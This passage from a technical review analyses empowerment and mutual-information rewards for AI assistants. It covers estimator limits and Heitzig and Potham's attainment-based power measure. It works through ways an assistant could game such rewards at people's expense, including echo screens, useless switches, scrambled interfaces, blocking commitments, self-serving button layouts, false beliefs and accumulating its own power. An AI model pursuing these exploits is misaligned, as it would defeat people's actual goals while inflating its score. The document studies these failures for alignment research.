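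*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses the difference between two learned scores as its reward. This leaves out the mean over candidates, so the reward has neither this ceiling nor the guarantee that came with it. The difference can be large in a situation where the person's action hardly matters, if the network that includes the action predicts well there and the network that ignores it predicts badly.

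*MINE*, or mutual information neural estimation, is based on a formula by Donsker and Varadhan. A network known as a *critic* assigns a number T to each pair of action and outcome, and

I(A; S′) ≥ E_real[T] − log E_shuffled[e^T],

with equality for the best possible critic. The second term is there to stop the critic from gaining by giving every pair a high number. Because of the exponential, however, a few rare pairs can dominate that term. If the sample misses them, the term comes out too small and the estimate too large. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, describe the extreme case, in which the critic gives a large number F to every real pair in the sample and 0 to every shuffled one. The estimate is then F. A critic flexible enough to memorize its data could reach that figure however little control there was.

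Even a perfect critic leaves the estimate noisy. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that the variance of a close relative of MINE is at least

(e^I − 1)/n,

where n is the number of samples and I is the true mutual information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The same limit applies to MINE itself as n becomes large. For the relative, a true value of 10 nats and 256 samples imply a standard deviation of more than 9 nats. Roughly speaking, each additional bit doubles the number of samples needed to keep the noise where it was.

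McAllester and Stratos compared several estimators on artificial data for which they knew the true value, using 128 samples at each training step. They used that value to tune each estimator, so the figures, all in nats, show its best case.

| True value | InfoNCE | Donsker–Varadhan | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.72 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 10.27 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
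| 106.29 | 4.85 | 61.96 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE stops at 4.85, the natural logarithm of 128. The Donsker–Varadhan and MINE columns make those methods look better than they usually are, because numerical failures ruined their estimates in other runs. The last column is McAllester and Stratos's own method, which resembles the Barber–Agakov bound but estimates both entropies with learned models. It was the most accurate by far, but it has no guarantee, and its estimate in the first row was slightly too high.

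McAllester and Stratos also proved a limit on any method whose lower bounds on mutual information are correct with 99 percent probability, whatever the data are like. With N samples (at least 50), the method's bound will stay below 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96 percent probability. With a million samples, it can certify no more than about 33 nats, or 47 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. The limit applies to what a method can guarantee, so a method that assumes more about the data may still give good estimates. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) found that estimates still level off when the true value is high. Its results suggest that the number of samples required grows exponentially with the mutual information for all estimators that make no assumptions about the data.

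### Gains from estimation error

The Barber–Agakov bound equals the person's true control minus the decoder's error, so an assistant can raise it by increasing the control or by reducing the error. Suppose that in one situation a person controls 3 bits, but the effects are hard to read and the decoder's error is 2 bits. In another, the person controls 2 bits and the decoder makes no errors. The scores are 1 bit and 2 bits, so the assistant will steer the person into the second situation, where they have 1 bit less control. For example, an assistant with this reward has a reason to replace a person's conversations with a set of four large buttons. Talking to a colleague may change a great deal, but in ways that are hard to trace back to particular words, while any decoder can read the effects of pressing a button.

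The contrastive estimators can also fail to reward real help. Song and Ermon tested whether estimates double when the data consist of two independent copies of the same problem, as true mutual information (MI) does. They used pairs of images, with part of each image hidden. For InfoNCE, MINE and the other estimators that compare real pairs with shuffled ones, the estimate hardly rose unless most of the image was hidden. An assistant rewarded by such an estimate might restore a person's control over a second, independent part of their life and receive almost no extra reward. Song and Ermon conclude that optimizing these estimates is "not necessarily related to optimizing MI".

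The choice of shuffled outcomes matters too. Belikov shows that if they come from anywhere in the data, and not from the person's current state, the estimator measures

I((S, A); S′) = I(S; S′) + I(A; S′ | S).

The first term is how well the current state predicts the next one, whatever the person does, and the second is the person's influence. An assistant could raise the first term by keeping the person in a routine. More data would not fix this, because even an accurate estimator would be measuring the wrong quantity. Myers and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting the score of the network that ignores the person's action, which cancels the first term if both networks are accurate.

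An assistant can also exploit states unlike any the critic has trained on, because the critic still outputs a score there, and that score may be far too high. Searching for the highest score makes this worse. If an assistant can reach 1,000 unfamiliar states, and the errors in their scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1 bit, the largest error will typically be more than 3 bits. The Barber–Agakov bound is safer when computed from fresh outcomes with a known H(A), because an untrained decoder guesses badly, which lowers the score. But many methods require a second network to predict a state's score in advance, which removes this protection because the network's prediction can be too high or too low.

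A perfect estimator would remove all of these gains, because it would assign the hard-to-read conversation its full 3 bits and would have no unfamiliar states.

### Exploits that survive a perfect estimator

Suppose a person controls the heating, lights and phone in their home by typing ten characters on a keyboard with 64 keys. Most strings do nothing, but the rest can put the home into 1,000 distinguishable arrangements, so the person has about 10 bits of empowerment. The assistant then disconnects the keyboard from the home and gives the person a screen that displays each character they type.

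The person can type 64¹⁰ possible strings, and each puts a different text on the screen. If every string is equally likely, H(A) is 60 bits. The decoder recovers every keystroke from the text and gives the true sequence a probability of 1, so log q is 0 and the bound is 60 bits. The bound is exact, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the actions. Ten keystrokes cannot have more than 60 bits of entropy, so the score is the highest possible even though nothing else in the home responds. Counting world states instead of sensor readings does not fix this, because the screen is part of the world.

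The assistant would also score 60 bits if it added the screen and left the home connected, so once the screen is there, keeping the heating working doesn't raise the score. InfoNCE with 256 candidates can't score above 8 bits, so it would hide the difference between the 10-bit home and the 60-bit screen without resolving it. Effective empowerment offers a little more protection, because a person who sees that nothing happens may stop typing, which lowers H(A). It offers none if the person likes watching the screen, or if training uses a simulated person who never gives up.

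Belikov describes several cases similar to the echo screen. An agent can write random symbols in a notebook or keep flipping a switch with many settings, much like the toggle board in the next section. Belikov also considers two agents that exchange messages. If one answers predictably, so that each answer reveals the message it received, the sender's empowerment can be as large as the logarithm of the number of possible messages. An assistant could therefore act as the echo screen by restating whatever the person writes.

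Small physical differences can have the same effect. If a person can set a dial to one part in a million, and an instrument can read it that precisely, the dial carries about 20 bits, even if no one could see the difference between neighbouring settings. Ji and colleagues use such differences in *The Geometry of Empowerment* to show that empowerment can grow without limit in continuous worlds. For any number of distinct behaviours and any distance, however small, there is a world where all their outcomes lie within that distance of one another.

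Something similar has happened in training. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents to raise their own empowerment. Each agent moves to a promising state, then uses a random code to select one of many *skills*, or behaviours, to carry out. The better a classifier can recover the code from the result, the higher the estimated empowerment of the state where the skill began. One task put an ant-shaped robot in an arena with a ball and measured its empowerment over all 42 features of the state, including the robot's joint angles. In one version of the method, the classifier and the robot's behaviour overfitted to tiny perturbations, and the estimates were high although the robot did nothing meaningful. The paper treats this as overfitting, and some of it may have been estimation error. But a perfect estimator might not have helped much, because tiny movements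 really can carry many bits of information in a nearly noiseless simulation.

### Testing the repairs

One remedy is to keep retraining the estimator while the assistant learns, so that data from newly visited states correct the errors there. *Scaling Empowered Agents* provides some evidence for this. Its classifier trains only on recent experience, and each episode includes both the search for a good state and the skills carried out from it, so the classifier learns about the states the agent actually visits. When Ji, Lin and colleagues trained the two behaviours separately, the ant no longer reached the middle of the arena, and in another task a robot gripper did not reliably reach the blocks it could move. But the overfitting to tiny perturbations occurred despite retraining. The classifier and the agent both score better when outcomes are easier to tell apart, so retraining can help them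 settle on a private code based on such perturbations. A further problem is that an assistant has to take real people into unfamiliar states before anyone can correct the estimate.

Conservative estimates prevent some overshooting but give the agent less useful feedback. The same paper tested this in Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 achievements such as making tools and collecting stone. Subtracting a normalizing term from the classifier's score turns it into a proper lower bound, but subtracting it from the start of training led the agent to learn far fewer achievements. Without the term, the agent earned more than nine per episode, but the scores no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment. Phasing the term in during training gave seven or eight. Song and Ermon proposed making MINE more cautious by limiting how far any single pair can move the second term. In some tests, this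 cut the variance nearly 100-fold with similar bias. However, *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* finds that this version substantially overestimates mutual information when training goes on too long.

A conservative score can also mislead the assistant without being too high. In the example of the conversation and the buttons, both scores were valid lower bounds, but the assistant chose wrongly because one was looser than the other.

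An *ensemble* is a set of estimators with different starting points or training data. The assistant could use their lowest score, or subtract a penalty when their scores differ. This should help most in unfamiliar states, where separately trained networks tend to make different errors. It should help less with shared errors. If every decoder reads buttons more easily than conversation, they will all produce the same wrong ranking. Their scores for the echo screen will also match, but those scores will be correct.

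The remaining option is to change what counts as an outcome. When the classifier received all 42 features, the more successful version of the method in *Scaling Empowered Agents* sent the ant to the middle of the arena, where it ignored the ball. When the classifier received only the ball's position, the ant walked to the ball and learned to kick it in different directions. In Craftax-Classic, the researchers counted only the agent's inventory, because including health would have rewarded control over its exact level, including through skills that lower it. In the continuous tasks, they also added random noise to the classifier's inputs so that movements smaller than the noise would not count. Noise of about one part in twenty would reduce the dial's reading from 20 bits to roughly 4. A simpler classifier also helped, because a more flexible one could overfit the collected data.

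These changes address the twitching robot better than the echo screen, because modest noise does not make an A on the screen look like a B. Leaving the screen out of the state would remove the incentive to build one, but it would also remove any credit for helping a novelist, whose work consists of text on a screen. The designer has to know what the person is using the screen for to decide whether it counts. The designer should make this choice, not the assistant, because Myers and colleagues warn about assistants that can restrict what they observe.

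### Exploitation in experiments with people

None of the assistance experiments in the previous section clearly showed an assistant learning to exploit a mutual-information estimator at a person's expense. The closest example is the occasional misplaced block in Du and colleagues' experiment, but that assistant had not learned to seek out errors in its estimate. Myers and colleagues trained an assistant against a learned estimate, but their kitchen and grid environments contained nothing like an echo screen.

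The direct evidence comes from agents that raise their own empowerment. Besides the twitching robot, *Scaling Empowered Agents* reports that an older method, LatentGCE, sometimes had the ant kick the ball into the corner of the arena, where the walls leave the ball few places to go and the ant should have little control over it. Either an inflated estimate for the corner or a badly trained policy would explain this. The researchers noticed the twitching and the corner kicks because they measured behaviour separately from the score, for example by recording the ant's distance from the ball.

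Developers who train language models against a learned model of human preferences have often seen the preference model's score keep rising after the answers have started to get worse. An empowerment estimate is also a learned reward, so strong optimization could well have the same effect, but nobody has measured how much optimization that would take. A small experiment could start to find out. In a grid with a few hundred states, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute a simulated person's true empowerment throughout training, while the assistant receives only the learned estimate. If the estimate kept rising after the true value had levelled off, the assistant would be exploiting the estimator. Adding an echo screen to the grid would test for the other problem, in which both values rise while the person gets less done.

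## Control over things that do not matter

The echo screen from the previous section would still get 60 bits with a perfect estimator, because empowerment counts any difference a person can make, wanted or not. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study this problem by comparing empowerment with two quantities that involve goals. They assume exact values throughout, so estimation error causes none of the failures below.

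### What a trajectory reveals about a goal

Suppose a person has one of N possible goals, and an observer considers them all equally likely. The person acts for a fixed number of steps while the observer watches the *trajectory*, the sequence of states the world passes through. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the goal G and the trajectory ξ:

Rev = I(G; ξ) = H(G) − H(G | ξ),

with everything conditional on the starting state. If there are four goals, the observer begins with 2 bits of uncertainty. Revelation is 2 bits if each goal leads the person into a different room, and 0 if the person ends up in the same hall whatever they want. It can never exceed log₂ N, however much else the person can influence.

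The main theorem places goal revelation in a chain:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment.

*Realised influence* is the information that a person's actions put into the trajectory while the person pursues their goals. It includes only the effect of actions on later events, because otherwise someone who called out the result of each coin toss would seem to control the coin.

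The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over all the ways the person could act, including the way they do act. The middle one holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the trajectory cannot contain more information about the goal than about the actions. Any difference between realised influence and revelation is influence that the goal does not explain, such as a random choice between equally good routes. If the person pursues each goal by a fixed rule, there is no such randomness and the two are equal.

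The floor comes from a guessing argument. An observer can guess the goal by checking which one the trajectory fulfils, provided that no trajectory fulfils two. This guess is right whenever the person succeeds, so frequent success implies that the trajectory reveals a lot. Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates errors in guessing to remaining uncertainty, turns this into bits. In the simplest version, if e is the average failure rate and is no higher than that of blind guessing,

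Rev ≥ log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. Two goals and a failure rate of 10 percent give a floor of about 0.53 bits. Four goals and no failures give 2 bits, which is also the most that revelation can be.

A high success rate therefore guarantees that the other three quantities are not too low. The reverse does not hold at either end of the chain, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a counterexample for each.

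### The toggle board

In the first example, a person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms. Each room is a possible goal, and nobody can leave a room after entering it. The hub also has a board of seven switches that can be set up or down but affect nothing else. At each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip a switch or wait. The assistant must either let the switches move and block the doors, or open the doors and freeze the switches.

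When the switches work, each step has eight distinguishable results: one of seven flips, or no change. Trying a blocked door counts as no change. Three steps allow 8³ = 512 different trajectories, so the person has log₂ 512 = 9 bits of empowerment. But someone who wants to enter a room will try its door and nothing will happen, so the trajectory is the same whichever room they want to enter.

With the doors open, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three steps, or never enter. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories, or about 3.70 bits. A person with a goal walks straight into the right room.

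| What the assistant enables | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals the person can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | None |
| Four doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | All four |

With N goals, m switches and T steps, the board scores T · log₂(m + 1), compared with log₂(NT + 1) for the goals. The board scores higher whenever there are at least N + 1 switches, and its lead grows without limit as the designer adds switches or steps. Real environments contain many things like these switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean but not where each particle of dust lies.

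The result also holds if only the final state counts. Three steps can then produce 64 arrangements of the board (6 bits), while the doors lead to five possible places (2.32 bits). It still holds if the doors are two-way and the person can walk freely among the hub and the rooms, which would allow 5³ = 125 trajectories, or just under 7 bits.

This result depends on the assistant having to choose. If it could enable everything, and the switches also worked from inside the rooms, the person would have 1,280 possible trajectories, or 10.32 bits. Empowerment doesn't reward locking people out as such. But opening all four doors would add only 1.32 bits to the original board, while three extra switches would add 1.38, so an assistant without the time or money to do both would install the switches.

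Effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves, avoids the problem only while the person keeps trying the doors. Realised influence is then 0 with the board and 2 bits with the open doors. If the person gives up on the doors and passes the time with the switches, choosing evenly among the seven flips and waiting, realised influence is the full 9 bits. The assistant therefore scores highest when the person has stopped trying to get what they wanted.

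Agents that learn skills by maximizing mutual information, like the twitching robot of the previous section, have found similarly useless kinds of control. In an experiment in *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020), an agent seemed to turn clockwise whichever skill it was using. *CIC* (2022) describes a grid of 100 cells in which an agent with four skills can get the maximum score by stepping to four neighbouring cells and ignoring the rest. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) explains that such an agent has no reason to go further, because once the results of two skills no longer overlap, making them more different does not raise the score. By the same measure, an assistant that offers a person four almost identical breakfasts gives them 2 bits of control, the same as offering four careers.

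### The scrambled interface

An assistant could instead maximize goal revelation, which is at most 2 bits in the example, regardless of the number of switches. But a person shut in the hub could still use the switches to signal which room they want, so revelation would reach 2 bits with every door still blocked.

The second example shows a more general failure. A person wants either tea or coffee, and a machine delivers the right drink 90 percent of the time. Otherwise it breaks down in the same way for both. An observer learns the goal nine times out of ten and learns nothing the other time, so revelation is 0.9 bits. Now suppose someone swaps the wires, so that asking for tea produces coffee and asking for coffee produces tea. The observer can still work out what the person wanted, so revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the success rate falls from 90 percent to zero and the floor from 0.53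 bits to zero.

The same holds for any number of goals, because revelation depends on how well the results distinguish the goals, not on which result belongs to which goal. Ten goals can be matched with ten results in 3,628,800 ways, all with the same revelation. Only one of these is fully correct, and a random one gets one goal right on average. An assistant that maximizes revelation has no reason to prefer the correct matching to any other.

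A person who notices the swap can press the other button, which restores the 90 percent success rate. The proof assumes they keep acting as before. Scrambling is therefore most harmful when people get only one attempt, as with an operation, or when they never see the result.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, noticed a one-step version of this problem in interfaces for people who control a device indirectly, for example with their eyes. Rearranging the keys of a keyboard at random leaves the information from keypress to typed character unchanged. Their remedy relies on the assumption that people give noisier commands when an interface confuses them. They therefore add a second term, the information that the current state S provides about the command X:

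I(S; X) + I(X; S′ | S) = H(X) − H(X | S, S′).

The score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with task success across 540,000 examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing games. In each of the five domains, people did best with the interface that scored highest. Twelve people then used a computer mouse with altered controls, and within 30 minutes the method found a mapping that let them reach targets faster than a random mapping did.

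However, the formula does not always penalize confusion. On a keyboard where every key still produces its own character, H(X | S, S′) is zero, so the score is H(X), the variety of the keypresses. Letters in ordinary English have about 4.2 bits of entropy and random letters have 4.7, so a confused user who hits letter keys at random would give the scrambled keyboard a higher score than a normal one. Checking whether people get what they intended requires no assumption about how they behave when confused.

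Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose making that check with records of real use. Let p be the share of attempts in which people achieve the goal they were pursuing, and q the chance that a typical trajectory would fulfil a goal picked at random. Then

Rev ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If there are four goals and each trajectory fulfils exactly one, q is 0.25. A success rate of 90 percent then guarantees 1.37 bits of revelation, and a rate of 25 percent guarantees none. Unlike the earlier floor, this one holds even when goals overlap. A success rate of zero still gives 0.42 bits, because consistently missing the goal is also informative, so anyone using the formula must check that p is above q. They must also know which goal each person was pursuing. The paper recommends the formula for monitoring an assistant, not for training it, because a system rewarded on this measurement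 would corrupt it.

### How often the measures agree

Both examples are contrived, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 random states, divided into 1,000 environments of 50. In each state, a person took one of eight actions, which led to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome was a goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to achieve a given goal.

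The chain held in all 50,000 states. On average, the person had 0.585 bits of empowerment, of which 0.497 revealed their goal. The guaranteed minimum was 0.274. Chance accounted for most of what the trajectories failed to reveal. In a third of the states, some information was also lost because two goals called for the same action.

The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8 percent of the environments. For goal revelation and the floor, which rises with the person's average success rate, the figure was 41.8 percent. Two random picks from 50 states would match 2 percent of the time. The disagreements were often small. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for revelation, and the state with the highest revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Roughly 79 percent of pairs of states were in the same order under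 empowerment and the floor.

Judging by these numbers, empowerment seems to be a fair guide to which of several random situations will let people reach their goals. But agreement fell as the researchers added goals and actions, and the simulation left out both causes of failure. It had no useless switches, because every outcome was a goal, and it scrambled nothing. Adding useless switches or scrambling can reduce the agreement to zero, and an assistant that can rebuild its surroundings could add either one itself.

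### Finishing uses up options

In the example with the doors, a person in the hub has 3.70 bits of empowerment over the next three steps. After entering a room they have none, although they now have what they wanted. If the assistant's reward at each step is the person's three-step empowerment, it collects 37 bits over ten steps if the person stays in the hub, but only 3.7 if they enter a room immediately.

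When the copilot that Du and colleagues trained hovered instead of landing, it kept options open. People often want to close options. Part of the purpose of a marriage vow is to rule out alternatives, and printing a book fixes an ending that could still change in draft. An assistant that only maximizes empowerment has a reason to obstruct the landing, the marriage and the book.

An assistant could keep a person's empowerment score high while preventing them from using their options, and the method depends on how the score is calculated. If the formula assumes that the assistant will keep out of the way, the assistant can leave the doors unlocked and block whichever one the person approaches. A formula that includes the assistant's future behaviour does not count doors that the assistant will always block. But the assistant can still keep the person from ever deciding by repeatedly raising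 one more thing to consider. The score stays high because the person remains free to enter at any time.

A longer horizon helps in some cases. A craft with limited fuel cannot hover forever, and a pilot who lands safely can do a great deal afterwards, so a long enough horizon may favour landing. A longer horizon helps less with a promise meant to last for life. One could reply that commitment really is a loss, justified only by what it makes possible. On that view, empowerment measures the loss correctly but leaves out what the person gets in return.

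### A panel that offers everything

Another failure can occur even when no options are missing. In a thought experiment from online discussions of empowerment, an AI gives a person a control panel for the whole universe. For any outcome the person might want, there is a combination of buttons that produces it. But the person is not clever enough to find the right combination, and most of the buttons they are likely to press serve the AI's ends.

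For example, suppose a panel has 1,000 buttons, each with a different result, so the person's empowerment is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. The assistant puts 100 results that serve its own goals on the first page, where the person makes 95 percent of their choices. Empowerment is still 10 bits, because it does not depend on which buttons the person is likely to press. If we instead measure influence using the person's real habits, and they press at random within each page, it only falls to about 7.1 bits, even though 95 percent of their choices serve the assistant.

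An assistant whose only goal was a high empowerment score would have no reason to favor particular buttons on the first page. But developers often combine empowerment with other rewards, as Du and colleagues did, and a company might add one for sales. Because rearranging the buttons does not reduce empowerment, even a very small reward for sales would determine which ones come first.

### Putting goals into the measure

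Attainment-based power adds up how reliably a person could reach each possible goal, which avoids several of these failures. A person who can reach k goals with certainty and no others has log₂ k bits of power. Open doors to the four rooms therefore give 2 bits, while switches that appear in no goal add nothing. Scrambling the wires lowers the score because it lowers the chance of reaching each goal.

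Under attainment-based power, the assistant also no longer has a reason to block a person forever, because a goal it will never let them reach adds nothing to the measure. Delay is harder to rule out. Attainment-based power also falls from 2 bits to 0 when the person enters a room, because one goal is now achieved and the other three are out of reach. Heitzig and Potham accept that their robot may ask for confirmation before it carries out an irreversible order, but argue that it will "eventually obey". In their worked example, where the person makes mistakes 10 percent of the time, the robot asks once. Their proof covers only a robot that gives no weight to the person's power at later times and commits in advance to how often it will ask.

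The control panel remains a problem if the assistant models the person as more rational than they are. A perfectly rational person would find the right button for every goal, so the panel would get the highest possible score. With Heitzig and Potham's model of human error, making a button hard to find lowers the score, but only if the model reflects the mistakes people would make with that particular panel.

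The list of goals determines whether the switches stay worthless. Heitzig and Potham require every state of the world to belong to at least one goal, a condition that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop. A designer could meet this condition by treating each complete state, including the position of every switch, as a separate goal. If there is no discount for delay, the person could then reach 64 goals with the board, which gives 6 bits, and only five with the doors, which gives 2.32 bits. A list with one goal for each room and one for the hub also covers every state, but it gives the board 0 bits and the doors 2.32. The condition allows both lists, so the designer still has to decide which differences in the world are worth wanting.

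## Measuring power by the goals a person could reach

Attainment-based power ignored the useless switches on the toggle board because no goal on the list involved them. Heitzig and Potham introduced the measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). In 2026, they derived a revised version from explicit requirements, or *axioms*. The score starts with one person's ability to reach one goal and builds up to a whole population over time.

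### From one goal to one person's power

A goal is a set of world states, namely those in which the person would have what they want. "Being in the library" is the set of all states in which the person is in the library, whatever else is true. For each goal g, the *capability* C measures how well the person could attain it from the current state s:

- C(s) = 1 if s belongs to g.
- C(s) = 0 if s does not belong to g and nothing more can happen.
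- C(s) = γ · E[C(s′)] otherwise, where s′ is the next state and E stands for an average.

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so C is the probability of reaching the goal, reduced a little for every step it takes. With γ = 0.99, a 90 percent chance of reaching the library in exactly three steps gives a capability of 0.87.

To compute the average, the assistant must predict what everyone will do. For the person in question, it uses a model of how they would act if they had goal g. For other people, it averages over the goals they might have. It repeats the calculation for every goal on the list and does not estimate which one the person actually has, even if they are already walking towards the library. It can still respond to people by making results depend on their actions, as a lift goes to the floor whose button is pressed.

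The designer supplies the model of the person, including their mistakes. In Heitzig and Potham's suggested version, the person sometimes acts out of habit. Otherwise, they choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(β · value), where value is how useful the action seems for reaching the goal. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always picks the action with the highest value.

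Individual power combines the capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list, and the exponent ζ is greater than 1. Take the hub with four open doors again, with one goal for each room and one for the hub, where the person already is. Someone who never makes mistakes has 2.32 bits, as before. With ζ = 2 and no discount, someone who takes the wrong door 10 percent of the time has log₂(1 + 4 × 0.9²), or 2.08 bits. Choosing doors at random leaves 0.32 bits.

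Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms, most of which appear here in plain words.

| Axiom | What it forces |
|---|---|
| Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to | Every goal counts alike |
| A goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which one ranks higher | The goals' contributions add up |
| A goal nobody could reach adds nothing | A capability of 0 contributes 0 |
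| Shifting capability from a harder goal to an easier one raises power | Contributions grow faster than capability |
| Delaying every goal equally does not change the ranking | Each contribution is C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power in two unconnected parts of life adds up | The total is a logarithm |

The last axiom works because the numbers of independent options multiply, so their logarithms add. Someone who can choose among four rooms and, independently, among eight songs can reach 32 combined goals, and log₂ 32 is 5 bits, 2 for the rooms plus 3 for the songs. The axioms allow a family of formulas for capability itself. Heitzig and Potham took the simplest, which they call a "pragmatic choice".

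They also argue that ζ = 2 is natural. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power. If chance picks the outcome regardless of what the person does, setting ζ = 2 gives them −log₂ k bits, so full control and pure chance are equally far from zero. But this argument assumes that the starting state satisfies no goal. The 2026 paper otherwise requires every state to satisfy at least one, a requirement that keeps individual power from falling below zero.

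The preference for reliable goals disadvantages people with difficult ones. Suppose a person has a 60 percent chance of reaching one goal and a 50 percent chance of reaching another. With ζ = 2, changing the chances to 70 and 40 percent raises the sum of their squares from 0.61 to 0.65. The assistant therefore has a reason to make the easier goal even easier, even if the person wants the other one.

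### Adding up people, moments and chances

The next formula combines the power of everyone in the population:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people.

The positive parameter ξ controls how strongly the formula favours equality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1, while two people with 3 bits and 1 bit give P = 0.68. The axioms behind the formula require that the score does not depend on who holds which amount of power, that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the score, and that adding an all-powerful person leaves it unchanged.

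Long-term power L then combines P over future moments u, starting from the current moment t, and averages over the possible futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^(u−t) · 2^(−ηP(u)))^ρ].

The assistant's own discount factor γᵣ makes later moments count less. The positive parameters η and ρ penalize uneven power over time and uncertainty about the future. With η = ρ = 1, a guaranteed 2 bits scores higher than an even chance of 1 or 3 bits. For both time and uncertainty, the axioms allow formulas that penalize inequality or risk, are neutral to it, or favour it. Heitzig and Potham chose to penalize both because they want the assistant to reduce inequality and uncertainty. The assistant then favours actions with a higher L, though it does not always take the one with the highest.

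A larger ξ gives weak people more protection. Heitzig and Potham prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k other people who have 1 bit each can make up for taking one person's last bit. With ξ = 1, the value they used in 2025, k can be at most 1. The assistant could therefore take away one person's last choice if that let two others go from two options each to five. To rule out such a trade against a million others, ξ would have to be about 20.

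An assistant that is averse to inequality may still divide resources unequally. If it divides money between two people and each person's power rises in proportion to their share, it splits the money evenly. But if power rises with the square of the share, so that half the money gives a quarter of a bit and all of it gives one bit, Heitzig and Potham find that the assistant gives everything to one person. How it divides resources therefore depends on what its world model implies about how people can use them.

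These formulas do not include the assistant's own power. In another example from the 2025 paper, an assistant opens boxes of switches, and only it can read the labels on most of the switches. It hands over the switches that the person can use and moves on to the next box, because handing over the rest would waste time. The person's power grows with every box, but more slowly than the assistant's.

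### How many options to offer

Heitzig and Potham work out how such an assistant would behave in small examples. It would ask people to confirm some orders, usually disable a button that destroys it, and sometimes give people false beliefs about one another. It would also limit how many options it offers.

Suppose the assistant can offer any number k of options, each satisfying a different goal. The person picks the right one with probability

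C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

because every wrong option attracts some of their choices. Since all k goals have the same capability, individual power is log₂ k + ζ log₂ C. Adding options raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is highest at about

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this gives about 19 options. The table shows what happens with other menus.

| Options | Person gets what they want | Attainment-based power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
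|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.36 | 9.97 |

Empowerment keeps rising as the menu gets longer because it does not count mistakes. Attainment-based power does better, but with ζ = 2 the menu that maximises it still leads the person to the wrong option almost half the time. At the best k, the success rate is about (ζ − 1)/ζ, unless the person chooses almost at random. If the person is more capable, the best menu is longer but the success rate stays about the same. For people to succeed about 90 percent of the time, a designer would need to set ζ to around 10, and the person with β = 3 would then get only two options.

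### Why the assistant makes commitments

People can pursue their goals better if they know how the assistant will react. The measure captures this because the model of the person can include what they know about the assistant. The assistant can therefore raise its score by making a *binding commitment*, a restriction on its own later actions that the person knows about and the assistant cannot undo.

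Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with a person who may want task A or task B. If the assistant does A without waiting, it satisfies one of the two goals, and the person has 0 bits of power. If it instead offers two unlabelled buttons and secretly plans how to respond to each, the person has to guess. Each goal then has a one-half chance of being met, and with ζ = 2, power is log₂(2 × 0.5²), or −1 bit. If the assistant commits to doing A after one button and B after the other, a person who presses the right button 95 percent of the time has 0.85 bits.

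If the assistant expects the person to press the right button less than 71 percent of the time, doing A without asking scores higher than offering the labelled buttons. An assistant that underestimates people may therefore make decisions for them, although the measure is meant to leave decisions to people.

The 2025 version of the model assumes that the person expects the worst action the assistant has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham explain that they included this assumption "not for realism" but to give the assistant a reason to commit. The 2026 version assumes less, letting a perfectly rational person have any beliefs that give some chance to every action still open to the assistant. If the assistant commits to the policy it would have followed anyway, the person can plan around it. They can then do at least as well for every goal, so their power cannot fall. Empowerment takes no account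 of what a person believes, so it gives the assistant no reason to label the buttons.

The proof covers a single person, and real assistants could not explain a complicated policy in full. Heitzig and Potham therefore consider an assistant with only a few buttons. It sorts the possible goals into as many groups as there are buttons, finds a policy that serves each group well, and labels one button for each policy. A goal with many similar versions on the list can then get a button more easily than a goal that appears only once.

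### The experiment with the locked door

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid world. A simulated person wanted to reach a green square but could not open the locked door in the way. The assistant did not know this goal, and its list of possible goals included every open cell. In the first phase of training, a learning program built a model of how the person would act for each goal. The researchers then kept this model fixed and trained the assistant to raise the person's power, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and both discount factors at 0.99.

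In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the assistant learned to pick up the key, unlock the door and step out of the way without a reward for the person's actual goal. But the experiment provides little evidence that this measure is better than others. It didn't compare the assistant with one trained on empowerment, and unlocking the door would also raise the person's empowerment, because the person could reach more cells. The grid also had no useless switches, and the list of goals suited the task.

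The 2026 paper is purely theoretical. Heitzig and Potham leave large-scale estimation and testing to a later paper.

### Raising the score by changing the goal list

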